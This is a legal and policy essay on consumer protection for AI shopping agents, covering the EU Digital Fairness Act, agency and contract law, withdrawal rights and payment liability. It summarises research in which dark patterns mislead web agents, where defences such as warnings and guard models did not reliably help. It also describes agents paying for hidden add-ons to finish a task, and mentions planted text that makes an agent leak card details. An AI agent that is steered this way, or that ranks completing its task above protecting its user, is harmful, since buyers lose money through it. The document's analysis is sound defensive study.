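Article 10 of the proposed DFA would close the gap that the DSA left. It would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. An agent provider could no longer avoid the prohibition by arguing that it does not run a platform.

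The proposal also extends the list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to Dolejš, the list has 62 entries, of which ten are dark patterns. They include:

- giving a false impression that a product is scarce;
- presenting refusal as the wrong choice;
- making it look as if the highlighted option is the only one;
- sending fake notifications;
- repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision;
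- making refusal deliberately complicated.

The last three come from *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights. She welcomes the blacklist because authorities have had to prove unfairness case by case, and these designs have spread even though existing law often prohibits them.

Whether Article 10 covers conversation depends on the meaning of "online interface". The DSA defines the term as any software, including websites and apps. If the DFA uses the same meaning, an agent is an interface even when it only converses with the buyer, and its provider "operates" it by giving the model instructions. Limiting the term to buttons and layout would make little sense, because the DFA regulates shopping agents a few articles later. Under either reading, the UCPD's rules on misleading and aggressive selling, which the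 DFA carries over, would apply to the conversation.

The blacklist is harder to apply. False scarcity and repeated attempts to reverse a decision work just as well in speech, and an agent can present refusal as the wrong choice without a button, for example by saying "Fine, keep the dog hair on your sofa." But the ban on making one option look like the only one fits an agent poorly, because recommending one vacuum cleaner out of fifty is its normal job. A sensible reading would allow a single recommendation as long as the user can easily ask for others, but would prohibit an agent from falsely saying "this is the only one that fits your budget." If courts find the entries hard to apply to conversation, the Commission could add to or modify the list of dark patterns through delegated acts, which is faster than passing a new law.

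*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports that power but proposes extending it to the whole blacklist, not just the digital entries. It also describes Article 29, which prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Article 29 matters for the approval settings that users would have to choose when they first use an agent. If a provider showed "never ask me" as a large green button and hid the stricter settings behind a link, Article 29 would probably prohibit the design, even though the provider had formally offered the choice.

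Article 17, on addictive design, lists certain AI interactions among the features that can encourage excessive use. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so a reply that guilts someone into chatting longer could be unlawful even if they buy nothing. But for addictive features, the DFA mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. She worries that companies will cite the option to turn them off as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

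*Digitalregeln*, a set of expert comments on the proposal (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), explains that a trader would have to remind the consumer when a free trial ends and could charge her only if she then expressly agreed. The rule would not cover a trial that costs a symbolic €1, so if an agent signed its user up for one, the subscription would continue unless she cancelled it.

There is also a risk that the DSA and the DFA could each defer to the other when a marketplace runs its own agent. The DSA's ban gives way to the UCPD, and the European Commission wants references to the UCPD to be read as references to the DFA. But according to Busch and colleagues, the DFA is supposed to give way to the DSA where the two overlap. Parliament and the Council can and should fix this in the negotiations, since such a marketplace would otherwise have an easy argument for delay.

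### How dark patterns work on agents

In the other kind of case, the shop's page misleads the agent. The experiments described earlier changed labels, positions and sentences in listings, while several newer ones test designs that consumer authorities take action against. These designs often misled agents, but the results differ on whether agents do worse than people.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a set of mock websites called TrickyArena, including a shop, a streaming service and a news site. They could switch each dark pattern on or off to compare the same task with and without it. They tested six web agents running on three language models. When a page contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The rate changed when the researchers altered a pattern's appearance or code.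 Some of a page's code is invisible to people, so a shop could in principle make a page more misleading for agents without human visitors noticing.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) report higher figures in *DECEPTICON*, a set of 700 web tasks, 600 generated for the study and 100 taken from real websites. Each task tests only one dark pattern and records whether the agent did what its user asked and whether the dark pattern had its intended effect. Dark patterns steered leading agents to the wrong outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. Warning the agents in their instructions and adding a second model as a guard did not reliably help.

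This result is less reassuring for providers than the research on list position, where more reasoning seemed to reduce the bias. A more capable agent may compare products better but handle a manipulative checkout worse. The agents in both studies date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how Muse or Dots would perform, but the trend across model sizes is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

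*SusBench* (2025) compared people and agents on more realistic pages. The researchers inserted nine types of dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites, creating 313 tasks, and tested five agents and 29 people. Most of the people did not notice the additions. People and agents both had trouble with preselected options, confusingly worded choices and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious designs. The 29 participants are too few for a precise comparison, but people and agents performed much more alike than in *DECEPTICON*, probably because the gap between them depends heavily on which designs a test includes and how well it hides them.

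This fits the earlier finding that a claim of low stock had little effect on GPT-4o. Agents seem fairly resistant to emotional appeals but much more vulnerable to designs that put the unwanted option on the easiest route through the page. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* when they tested agents, people and people supervising agents on 16 types of dark pattern. Agents often failed to recognise the design, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. For example, an agent told to buy a vacuum cleaner can complete the task by paying for both the vacuum cleaner and a $60 warranty already in the basket.

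People who watched an agent work avoided more dark patterns, but they also concentrated on the part of the screen where the agent was active, and found the job tiring. A buyer using an approval screen has less information than they had, because she sees only the result. If the agent's provider itemises the total, she can spot that it is $289 instead of $229, but she cannot see that the shop's page hid a cheaper delivery option.

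### Whether deceiving an agent deceives the consumer

Authorities can act against many ordinary dark patterns without settling this question. All three systems test whether a practice is *likely* to mislead consumers, so an authority does not have to find a person who was misled. A shop that shows the same fake countdown to everyone breaks the law because of its human visitors, even if a particular visitor was software. The question matters when a shop shows agents a different page, when a design works only on software, or when a buyer wants to prove that a practice aimed at her agent affected her own purchase.

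The argument for protection is that a shop can mislead a buyer through her agent. Consumer law is concerned with her decision, which a false statement can affect even if she never reads the original. If a shop falsely claims that only two items are left and the agent repeats this to her, she relies on the shop's claim, just as she would if a friend helping her choose had repeated it. Neither the UCPD nor the DMCC Act specifies that a person must be the first to receive the false information.

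Under long-standing agency law, which governs people who act for others, what a human agent learns on the job generally counts as known to the person she represents. A seller who lies to a buyer's representative also cannot usually escape liability by arguing that it never spoke to the buyer. Software is not a legal agent in this sense, so these rules apply to it only by analogy.

Recent developments somewhat strengthen the analogy. Legal 500 reports that, according to the preamble to the DFA, using an agent does not waive a consumer's rights, even when the agent buys entirely on its own. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet browser. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. If an agent's visit to a shop is legally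 the user's visit, one could readily argue that the shop is also showing the user whatever it shows the agent. But the case concerned an anti-hacking law, and a court could easily accept that the user made the visit without accepting that she was deceived during it.

The opposing argument is that consumer law protects human perception. EU law defines a consumer as a natural person and describes the average consumer as "reasonably observant", which implies someone who looks and thinks. On this view, software has no beliefs, so a shop cannot, strictly speaking, deceive it.

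The history of fraud law supports this reading. English courts long doubted that a machine could be deceived. Parliament resolved that doubt for criminal fraud in the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements submitted to a system even if no human is involved. Germany had created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986, because ordinary fraud there requires a person to be mistaken. Both legislatures thought they needed to cover machines explicitly. The consumer statutes do not do so, and a shop's lawyer would argue that courts should not add that coverage themselves.

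The comparison is limited because ordinary fraud in Germany depends on a victim's actual mistake, whereas the UCPD test concerns likely effects on a decision. A better, practical objection is that agents respond to things no person would consider manipulative, such as whether a product sits in the top row, and these preferences change with each update. If every design that influenced an agent counted as deception, a shop could break the law by reordering its products. It makes more sense to hold the agent's provider responsible for those weaknesses, because the provider can test for them and the shop cannot.

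That objection is strong for neutral design choices but weak for lies. A shop does not need to know how a model works to avoid saying it has two vacuum cleaners when it has forty. The objection is also weak when a shop detects agents and adds a preselected warranty only to the pages they see, since it has no honest reason to do so. The UCPD requires traders to act with "professional diligence", meaning the care and good faith one can reasonably expect of them, and this could be the best available ground for challenging such practices. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes extending this requirement into a standard of "digital professional diligence", which traders would breach by exploiting digital imbalances between themselves and consumers. An authority would still have to show an effect on the average consumer's behaviour, even though only the agent encountered the design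 directly.

American law can avoid the problem of perception because Section 5's unfairness test requires unavoidable injury, not a mistaken belief. Adding $60 to the orders of thousands of agents injures the people who pay. A buyer who approved an itemised total could probably have avoided the injury, but one who let the agent buy alone had no such opportunity, although the shop would argue that she chose to give it up. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case of this kind.

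*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Christoph Busch's July 2026 report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers "no equivalent protection for the agents acting on their behalf". Busch attributes the gap to the law's assumption that the buyer is human. Agents increasingly deal with shops through direct software connections, without a screen, which makes rules about buttons and displays impossible to follow. Busch is right that no provision mentions misleading an agent, but a shop that lies to an agent probably already breaks the law if the false claim reaches the buyer in the agent's summary. The gap is therefore narrower than he suggests, and is limited to designs that mislead only software, in purchases that no person reviews.

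The DFA would only partly fill this gap. Busch and colleagues note that the proposal covers AI buying agents, which the DSA and the AI Act do not regulate, but its main article on them binds the trader that offers the agent. The most useful text for regulating the shop that sells to the agent is the end of Article 10's general ban, which covers interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". A court could find that a hidden warranty distorts a buyer's economic behaviour when her agent pays for it, even if she saw nothing, but it could also decide that the agent's behaviour is not hers. Parliament and the Council could resolve this uncertainty by adding a few words to the ban so that it explicitly covers interfaces that deceive software acting for a consumer.

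## Whether the purchase binds the buyer and how it can be undone

A buyer whose agent has paid for a hidden warranty or the wrong vacuum cleaner will first want to know whether she has to keep it. That depends on five questions:

1. Did the agent have authority to place the order?
2. Did its actions create a contract?
3. Did the seller give the information the law requires?
4. Did anyone accept the duty to pay?
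5. Can the buyer withdraw anyway?

If the buyer reviewed and approved the order herself, there is seldom doubt that the agent had authority to place it or that a contract was formed. Both questions become difficult when the agent bought without asking or ordered something other than what she approved.

### What the buyer authorised

When one person buys on behalf of another, agency law decides whom the purchase binds. A woman who sends a friend to buy a vacuum cleaner for under $250 has to honour a purchase at $229, because she authorised it. She may also have to honour one at $400 if her own conduct gave the shop good reason to believe that the friend could place the order. The friend then had "apparent authority", and a limit she mentioned only to the friend does not count against the shop. Her claim is then against the friend. She can also become bound by approving an unauthorised purchase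 afterwards, for instance by using the vacuum cleaner once she knows what happened, so she should complain quickly.

These rules apply to software only by analogy, and an AI agent has no money to compensate anyone. A court could instead treat the agent as a tool and its order as the buyer's own. Under either approach, a buyer who gave an agent her shop login and her card will find it hard to argue that the order had nothing to do with her.

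Vague instructions weaken a buyer's position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a buyer, Marla, whose agent finds a product, gets her assent and pays with her card. In a second version, her request is less precise and the search turns up a rare copy of a book. If she never mentioned a price, it is difficult to say that an expensive copy was outside her instructions.

The law firm Pinsent Masons warns British retailers that an agent's authority to buy may also be hard to prove afterwards if the instruction passed through several pieces of software. It advises them to cover agents' orders in their terms of sale, and says that a dispute may require detailed evidence of how the agent reached its decision. The agent's provider, rather than the buyer or the shop, usually holds that evidence.

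### Contracts and errors under US law

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms, and a person and a program can also form one. UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent", and its official comments treat it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. A federal law, the E-Sign Act, adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind, which again raises the question of authority. If an order comes through the buyer's account and is paid for with her card, the shop will usually be able to show that there is a contract.

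Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return what she received. She also must not have used it or benefited from it. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

Section 10 therefore does not cover most mistakes involving an independent shopping agent. The table gives the example of an order for 11 vacuum cleaners instead of one.

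| How the error happened | Can the buyer undo the order under section 10? |
|---|---|
| She typed 11 into the shop's own chatbot, which ordered at once | Yes, if she meets the other conditions |
| She typed 11 into the shop's chatbot, then confirmed a summary showing 11 | No, because she had a chance to correct it |
| She typed 11 into her own agent, which ordered 11 from the shop | Probably not, because she made the error with her own agent and not the shop's |
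| She typed 1 and her agent ordered 11 | No, because she made no error |

The result in the last row is odd because a buyer who did nothing wrong has less protection than one who mistyped. The drafters expected people to make mistakes when dealing with a business's software, and did not plan for consumers with software of their own.

She can still rely on the general law of mistake, which is less generous. An American court may release a buyer from a contract if she was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake made the deal materially worse for her, and she had not accepted the risk of it. She must also show that the shop had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop may have had reason to know if it sent 11 identical vacuum cleaners to one apartment, but not if it sold her a single one for $400. In the second case, the shop can also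 argue that a buyer who lets software spend her money without asking her has accepted some risk.

Under English law, whether a purchase binds the buyer can also depend on what the other side knew, which is hard to determine when both sides are programs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price after considering what the programmer of the winning side's software had known or believed when he wrote it. English courts often consider Singaporean rulings, but this test suits software that follows fixed trading rules much better than a language model, whose developers had no particular purchase in mind.

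### Terms of service that nobody read

A contract for a $229 vacuum cleaner may come with twenty pages of terms, including a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Under section 14 of UETA, ordinary law determines the content of the contract, including whether those terms bind a buyer who never saw them.

American courts generally enforce online terms against a consumer if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she did something that clearly showed agreement, such as ticking a box. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could find only by scrolling below the download button. When an agent ticks the box, the notice is shown to software, and the consumer herself has not agreed to any particular terms.

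The shop still has a fair argument that its terms bind the buyer. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court held a company to a website's terms although only its automated program had visited the site each day and nobody had clicked to agree. But Verio was a business that admitted it knew the terms, while a shopper who has never seen the site can honestly say she didn't. No US court appears to have decided the question for a consumer's shopping agent. If the agent had authority, the buyer is probably bound to buy the product at the agreed price, but whether an arbitration clause binds her is more doubtful. If she opened an account with the shop herself, she may have accepted its terms then, in which case her use of an agent makes little difference.

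EU law gives the buyer more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and the directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those she had no real opportunity to read before the contract. A shop could argue that her agent had that opportunity, and the directive has no rule on whether that is enough.

### Whether a shop can keep agents out

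Some shops do not want to deal with agents at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts to browse and buy at their direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban pending trial, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

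The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Because the assistant depends on the user for direction, the court treated the visit as the user's own. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that no appeals court had faced the question before and that the answer is limited to the facts presented. The result might be different for an agent that ran entirely on its provider's computers and logged in while the user slept.

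Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

The ruling reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) means that retailers, at least on the facts of this case, no longer have an easy way to get a court to stop an agent's provider. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, which is slightly too strong. The court considered two anti-hacking laws at an early stage of one case, and it did not order Amazon to admit anyone. Retailers can still use technical barriers, as Amazon did against Meta's Muse, forbid agents in their terms, and close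 the accounts of customers who use them.

The ruling may also disadvantage buyers, because a retailer can now argue more confidently that the user accepted the terms on the way to the checkout. The court did not rule on that argument.

### Information and the order button in Europe

EU law leaves most of contract formation to the member states, so the rules on authority and mistake differ between, for example, Germany and Ireland. The CRD adds common duties for online sales, and the UK's 2013 regulations copy nearly all of them. Directly before the order, the seller must show the consumer the main characteristics of the product and the total price, and for a subscription also its duration and the cost per billing period. The seller must prove that it did so. The consumer does not have to pay any extra charge that the seller failed to mention.

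No court has yet decided whether a seller that informs a consumer's agent has informed the consumer. One practical argument that it has is that an agent can take in far more of the information than a person would. But if the agent reads about a €15 delivery charge and leaves it out of its summary, the consumer doesn't learn about the charge. The seller must also confirm the contract on a durable medium, such as an email, soon after the sale, and that confirmation may be the first information about the purchase that a person sees.

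The strictest rule is Article 8(2) of the CRD, which requires the seller to ensure that the consumer, when placing the order, explicitly acknowledges that it obliges her to pay. If she places the order with a button, the button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller does not comply, the order does not bind her. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booked on Booking.com, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is.

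It is unclear whether an agent can press that button on the buyer's behalf. The wording suggests that a human must press it, because the consumer has to acknowledge the duty to pay at the moment of ordering, and an instruction given three weeks earlier does not acknowledge this particular order. But people have always been able to conclude contracts through representatives, and the rule exists to protect consumers who do not realise that a click will cost them money. A buyer who told her agent to spend up to €100 knew she would have to pay. Letting the agent press the button is the more sensible reading for a simple purchase within her limits, but a court could reasonably prefer the literal one. Busch's report for CERRE lists the question among the most urgent for legislators to settle.

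In the meantime, the seller bears the risk that the order binds nobody, even if it labelled its button correctly and could not tell that software pressed it. If the agent exchanges data directly with the shop's systems, the seller must still obtain an acknowledgement, but the instructions on labelling a button cannot apply because there is no button.

Purchases with approval can avoid this problem. An agent provider can show the total and a button reading "Buy and pay €229" on its own approval screen, then send the seller a record of the buyer's confirmation. Under *Fuhrmann-2*, a button that says only "Confirm" is risky, even with a face scan. The seller has to rely on the provider to get the wording right, so the seller should make correct wording a condition of accepting the agent's orders.

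### The right to withdraw

For most goods, an EU or UK buyer can avoid these arguments by sending the product back. The CRD gives her 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, whether the agent misunderstood her, was misled by a page or did exactly what she asked. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, though it can wait until the goods come back or she proves she sent them. She usually pays the return postage, and she loses part of the refund if she did more than try the product out. She can run the vacuum cleaner over a carpet to test it, but using it for a week may reduce her refund.

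For goods, the 14-day withdrawal period starts when they arrive, so a buyer who didn't know about the order still has time to cancel it. For services and digital content, it starts when the contract is made. If an agent signs its user up for a streaming service on 1 March and she notices on 20 March, she is too late to withdraw, unless the seller failed to tell her about the right to do so, which extends the period by up to 12 months.

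The right also has exceptions, and several of them cover things people like to delegate:

- goods made to the buyer's specifications;
- goods that spoil quickly;
- sealed goods that cannot go back for health or hygiene reasons once opened;
- hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a specific date;
- downloads and other digital content, once supply has begun with the consumer's express consent and her acknowledgement that she thereby loses the right.

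The right of withdrawal does not cover flights. The exception for digital content causes the most trouble for agents, because shops obtain the required consent with a tick box at checkout. An agent trying to finish its task will tick the box, and may give up its user's right to a refund without telling them. The CRD requires the consumer's own consent, so it is doubtful whether an agent's tick counts, as with the order button. A careful provider would have its agent leave the box unticked or ask the user first.

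Since June 2026, traders in the EU must also provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where they sell, so that leaving a contract is about as easy as entering it. An agent that orders through a data connection does not encounter this function. CERRE raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", an equivalent that software could use directly. An agent could then return products as easily as it buys them, as well as undo mistakes. Sellers would have less reason to support this, because they already bear most of the cost when purchases go wrong under this system.

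A contract term that waives the right does not bind the consumer, so a shop may not declare orders placed by AI agents non-returnable.

American buyers have no general right to cancel an online purchase. The FTC's cooling-off rule gives them three days to cancel certain sales made at home or in temporary locations, but it doesn't cover sales made entirely online. If the product matches its description and the shop's return policy doesn't help, the buyer can only turn to section 10 of UETA, the law of mistake, or her card issuer and bank. An agent that buys without asking is therefore considerably riskier to use in Ohio than in Austria. A provider could reduce the difference by having the agent buy only from shops that accept returns.

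### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics that drafts model legislation, has worked on these gaps for several years. Its rules have no legal force, but they show what a more complete system might contain. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) start from the premises that a decision should not lose its legal effect merely because software made it, and that the law should attribute the decision to the "operator", the party that decided to use the software for the purpose in question. In a purchase, the operator would presumably be the buyer, though one could argue that the agent provider operates the system and the buyer only makes requests.

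A later project, specifically on consumers, produced the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The project team checked the existing directives in 2023 and then drafted model rules for "digital assistants", a term that covers shopping agents. The Institute's members adopted the rules in April 2025. They cover how a provider must design the assistant, the contract under which it supplies the assistant to the consumer, the "algorithmic contracts" that the assistant then makes, and the provider's liability to third parties. Larger businesses have greater obligations.

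The buyer has one contract with the seller of the vacuum cleaner and another with the agent provider. Separating them makes disputes easier to analyse, because an agent that ignores her limit may have bound her to the first and breached the second. In ordinary EU law the two tend to get mixed up.

Deciding how to treat an agent's unexpected decisions has proved harder. Twigg-Flesner (2023), in *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law*, slides by one of the project's leaders, still listed "unexpected decisions" as part of the "big question" for the model rules. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also asked the Commission to clarify the rules on contracts that AI systems manage, and pointed to the systems' unexpected actions. Leaving the loss with the buyer makes her pay for defects she cannot inspect, while shifting it to the seller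 makes honest shops insure customers against their own software. The agent provider is the strongest candidate to bear the loss, because it can test the agent and spread the cost over all its users. But CERRE observes that existing EU law gives little specific guidance on how to divide the risk among buyer, seller and provider.

### Approval settings under the DFA

The DFA would regulate when the buyer hands over control. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. This definition is independent of the one in the AI Act. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that it could cover simpler tools with fixed rules, and that a system remains covered even if its user approves every purchase. A printer that reorders its own ink would probably qualify. The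 Commission's 2024 review of consumer law already gave such devices as an example of automated contracting, according to Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6*.

Under Article 26, the trader that offers the system would have to take its users through the following steps:

1. It provides clear, easily accessible controls for the agent's settings.
2. On first use, the consumer actively chooses to approve all contracts, some or none. Her criteria for "some" could include a maximum price or a date on which her choice expires.
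3. The trader confirms her choice on a durable medium.
4. She can change the choice at any time.
5. Whenever the agent asks for approval, it first shows her the basic information about the contract, including the price and the identity of the seller.

Because the buyer must choose actively, a provider could not make "never ask" the default. The confirmation would also give both sides evidence of what she authorised, which is missing in disputes today. The rule on commercial links would require a provider that earns money from the sale to ask for approval in any case.

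Article 27 eases the duties to give information when software acts on both sides of a sale. Requiring a prominent display makes little sense when two programs are exchanging data. The buyer still has to find out what she has bought, so it matters how much of the information reaches her afterwards.

Before the proposal, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that no such rules were necessary because existing EU law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where automation is involved. The Portuguese consumer group DECO (2025) disagreed, saying that people dealing with chatbots and virtual assistants too often do not know that they have made a contract and may never have actively consented to one. The problem with the order button also suggests that such rules are needed, for sellers as much as for buyers.

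A more serious criticism is that the DFA leaves users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal raises this about the off switches for addictive features, which she expects to end up like cookie banners, as confusing settings that everyone clicks away and later blames on Brussels. She leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but the criticism applies quite well to them too. New users have to pick a level of autonomy before they have seen the agent buy anything, and many will choose whatever gets them past the screen.

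Busch gives the main reply in a comment on the proposal, which is that the rules are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Autoplay is also a different case, because a legislator can turn it off for everyone with little downside. People use shopping agents in order to delegate, and a legislator cannot decide how much a shopper wants to delegate, so she has to make some choice herself.

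Not everything has to depend on the choice, however. In his earlier report for CERRE, Busch proposed "mandatory circuit-breakers", such as requiring a person to reconfirm purchases above a certain value or of certain kinds of product, together with stricter design rules for agents that buy alone. Under Article 26, the consumer sets the maximum price herself, and she may set none. A fixed list of purchases that always need approval would protect people who click past the setup screen. Parliament and the Council could add one and still let consumers delegate purchases such as the weekly groceries.

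### "Under 100 euros"

Suppose a woman in Dublin tells her agent to buy replacement filters for under €100, and has allowed it to buy without asking her first. It finds a set for €94 and presses a button labelled "Order now". In pale text below the button are the terms of a subscription: the same set will arrive every month, at €94, until she cancels. She notices when the second charge appears on her card. The plan would cost €1,128 over a year.

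The agent had authority to buy one set but not, on any natural reading of her words, to start a subscription. The second payment brought the total to €188. The seller will argue that it could not have known her limit and that she gave the software her card. She can reply that using a card for one purchase does not suggest permission for an open-ended plan. A court might hold her to the first set and release her from the rest, but that is uncertain.

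She has better arguments, which do not depend on what an agent can do. The seller had to show the duration and the monthly cost clearly and prominently just before the order, and pale text under the button almost certainly falls short, whether a person or a program reads it. Under the Commission's guidance on the CRD, the button's label, "order now", is also unlikely to be clear enough about the duty to pay. If a court agrees, the order does not bind her. The second set is then an unsolicited delivery, which EU law allows a consumer to keep without paying.

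If the button had read "Buy now", her position would be weaker. The 14-day withdrawal period for regular deliveries of goods starts when the first parcel arrives, so it ended before the second charge, unless the seller never told her about her right to withdraw. She could also cite the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on Sofatutor, an online tutoring service. The Court held that a free trial which turns into a paid subscription normally carries one right to withdraw, but that the consumer gets a second when the paid subscription starts if the trader did not clearly explain the cost at the outset. Her first set was not free, so she would need to persuade a court to extend this reasoning to her case.

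In the US, the order would probably create a contract under section 14 of UETA. Section 10 would not help her, because the error was the agent's, not hers. She would have a better argument under ROSCA, the federal law on subscriptions, because the seller hid the terms and had to get her express informed consent before charging her. Whether an agent's click can supply that consent is as unsettled as the European question about the button, but even a person's click would be doubtful consent to terms in pale text.

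The DFA's approval settings might not have protected her either. If she had asked to approve only purchases above €100, an agent that compared this limit with the first charge of €94 would have bought without asking her. To prevent that, she would have had to think of subscriptions when she first set it up. A provider can avoid this problem by having the agent compare the limit with everything the order commits her to pay, and always ask before agreeing to a recurring payment.

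## Getting money back through payment rules

A right to cancel is worth little if the seller has disappeared or won't pay. The buyer's bank or card issuer may still have to return the money, depending on how she paid and what went wrong. Suppose the purchase is a $900 laptop. Payment law distinguishes three cases:

- **A stranger used the agent.** A thief takes over her account with the agent and orders the laptop for himself.
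- **The agent exceeded its instructions.** She set a limit of $600, and it spent $900.
- **The agent followed its instructions but was misled.** She allowed $1,000 for a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The listing promised that, but the laptop has 8 GB.

### Debit payments in the US

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover money that leaves a bank account electronically, including by debit card. They limit how much a consumer can lose through unauthorised transfers after someone steals her card or login.

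| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on further transfers that earlier notice would have prevented |

Reporting late increases her loss only if the bank could have stopped a transfer had she reported on time. If she discovers the theft from the $900 charge, she loses at most $50, even if she waits a week to report it. But if she learns on Monday that someone has her login, tells nobody, and the thief orders the laptop on Friday, she could lose $500.

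The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. It also cannot hold the consumer liable for any of an unauthorised transfer unless it has told her about her potential liability, whom to notify and which days are its business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. Giving an agent a prepaid debit card, as some OpenClaw users do, limits the loss to the card's balance. However, the card's issuer generally does not have to apply the legal limits on liability until it has verified the holder's identity.

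### Whether an agent is a "person"

Under the US federal regulations published in the eCFR, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if she gave that person her "access device" (a card, code or other way into the account), unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If she lends a friend her debit card to spend $600 and the friend spends $900, the bank does not owe her a refund.

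Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", so the exception for a person to whom the buyer gave her card does not cover software. She still bears the loss, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If only her software was involved, the bank can say that she made the payment herself, using a tool. If the agent provider made the payment, the exception applies, because the provider is an organisation and she gave it her card.

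Her best counterargument is that she gave much narrower access. If a wallet issued a payment token for a single purchase of up to $600, she arguably never gave anyone the means to spend $900. She would also need to send the laptop back, because keeping it would count as a benefit. No court or regulator has decided whether the exception covers AI agents.

She is better protected against outright theft. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that someone tricked into sharing her account details has not "furnished" an access device. A fake shopping app that collects logins therefore does not trigger the exception. The same should be true if planted text makes a genuine agent reveal a card number that a thief then uses. If the text instead makes the agent pay a fake shop, her claim is weaker, because she deliberately gave the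 agent access to her money.

An agent provider might also owe refunds if it counts as a financial institution. The CFPB treats a business as one if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. It is unclear whether a wallet's payment token counts as an access device.

### What banks now tell their customers

In October 2026, large American banks were finding unvetted AI agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Several banks then rewrote their terms. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority. Customers must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof of this and show it on request. They remain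 responsible until the bank has been notified.

JPMorgan Chase's terms make customers responsible for all losses from outside AI agents. Citi's terms do the same, even if someone hacks the agent, but they do not apply to Citi's own agents.

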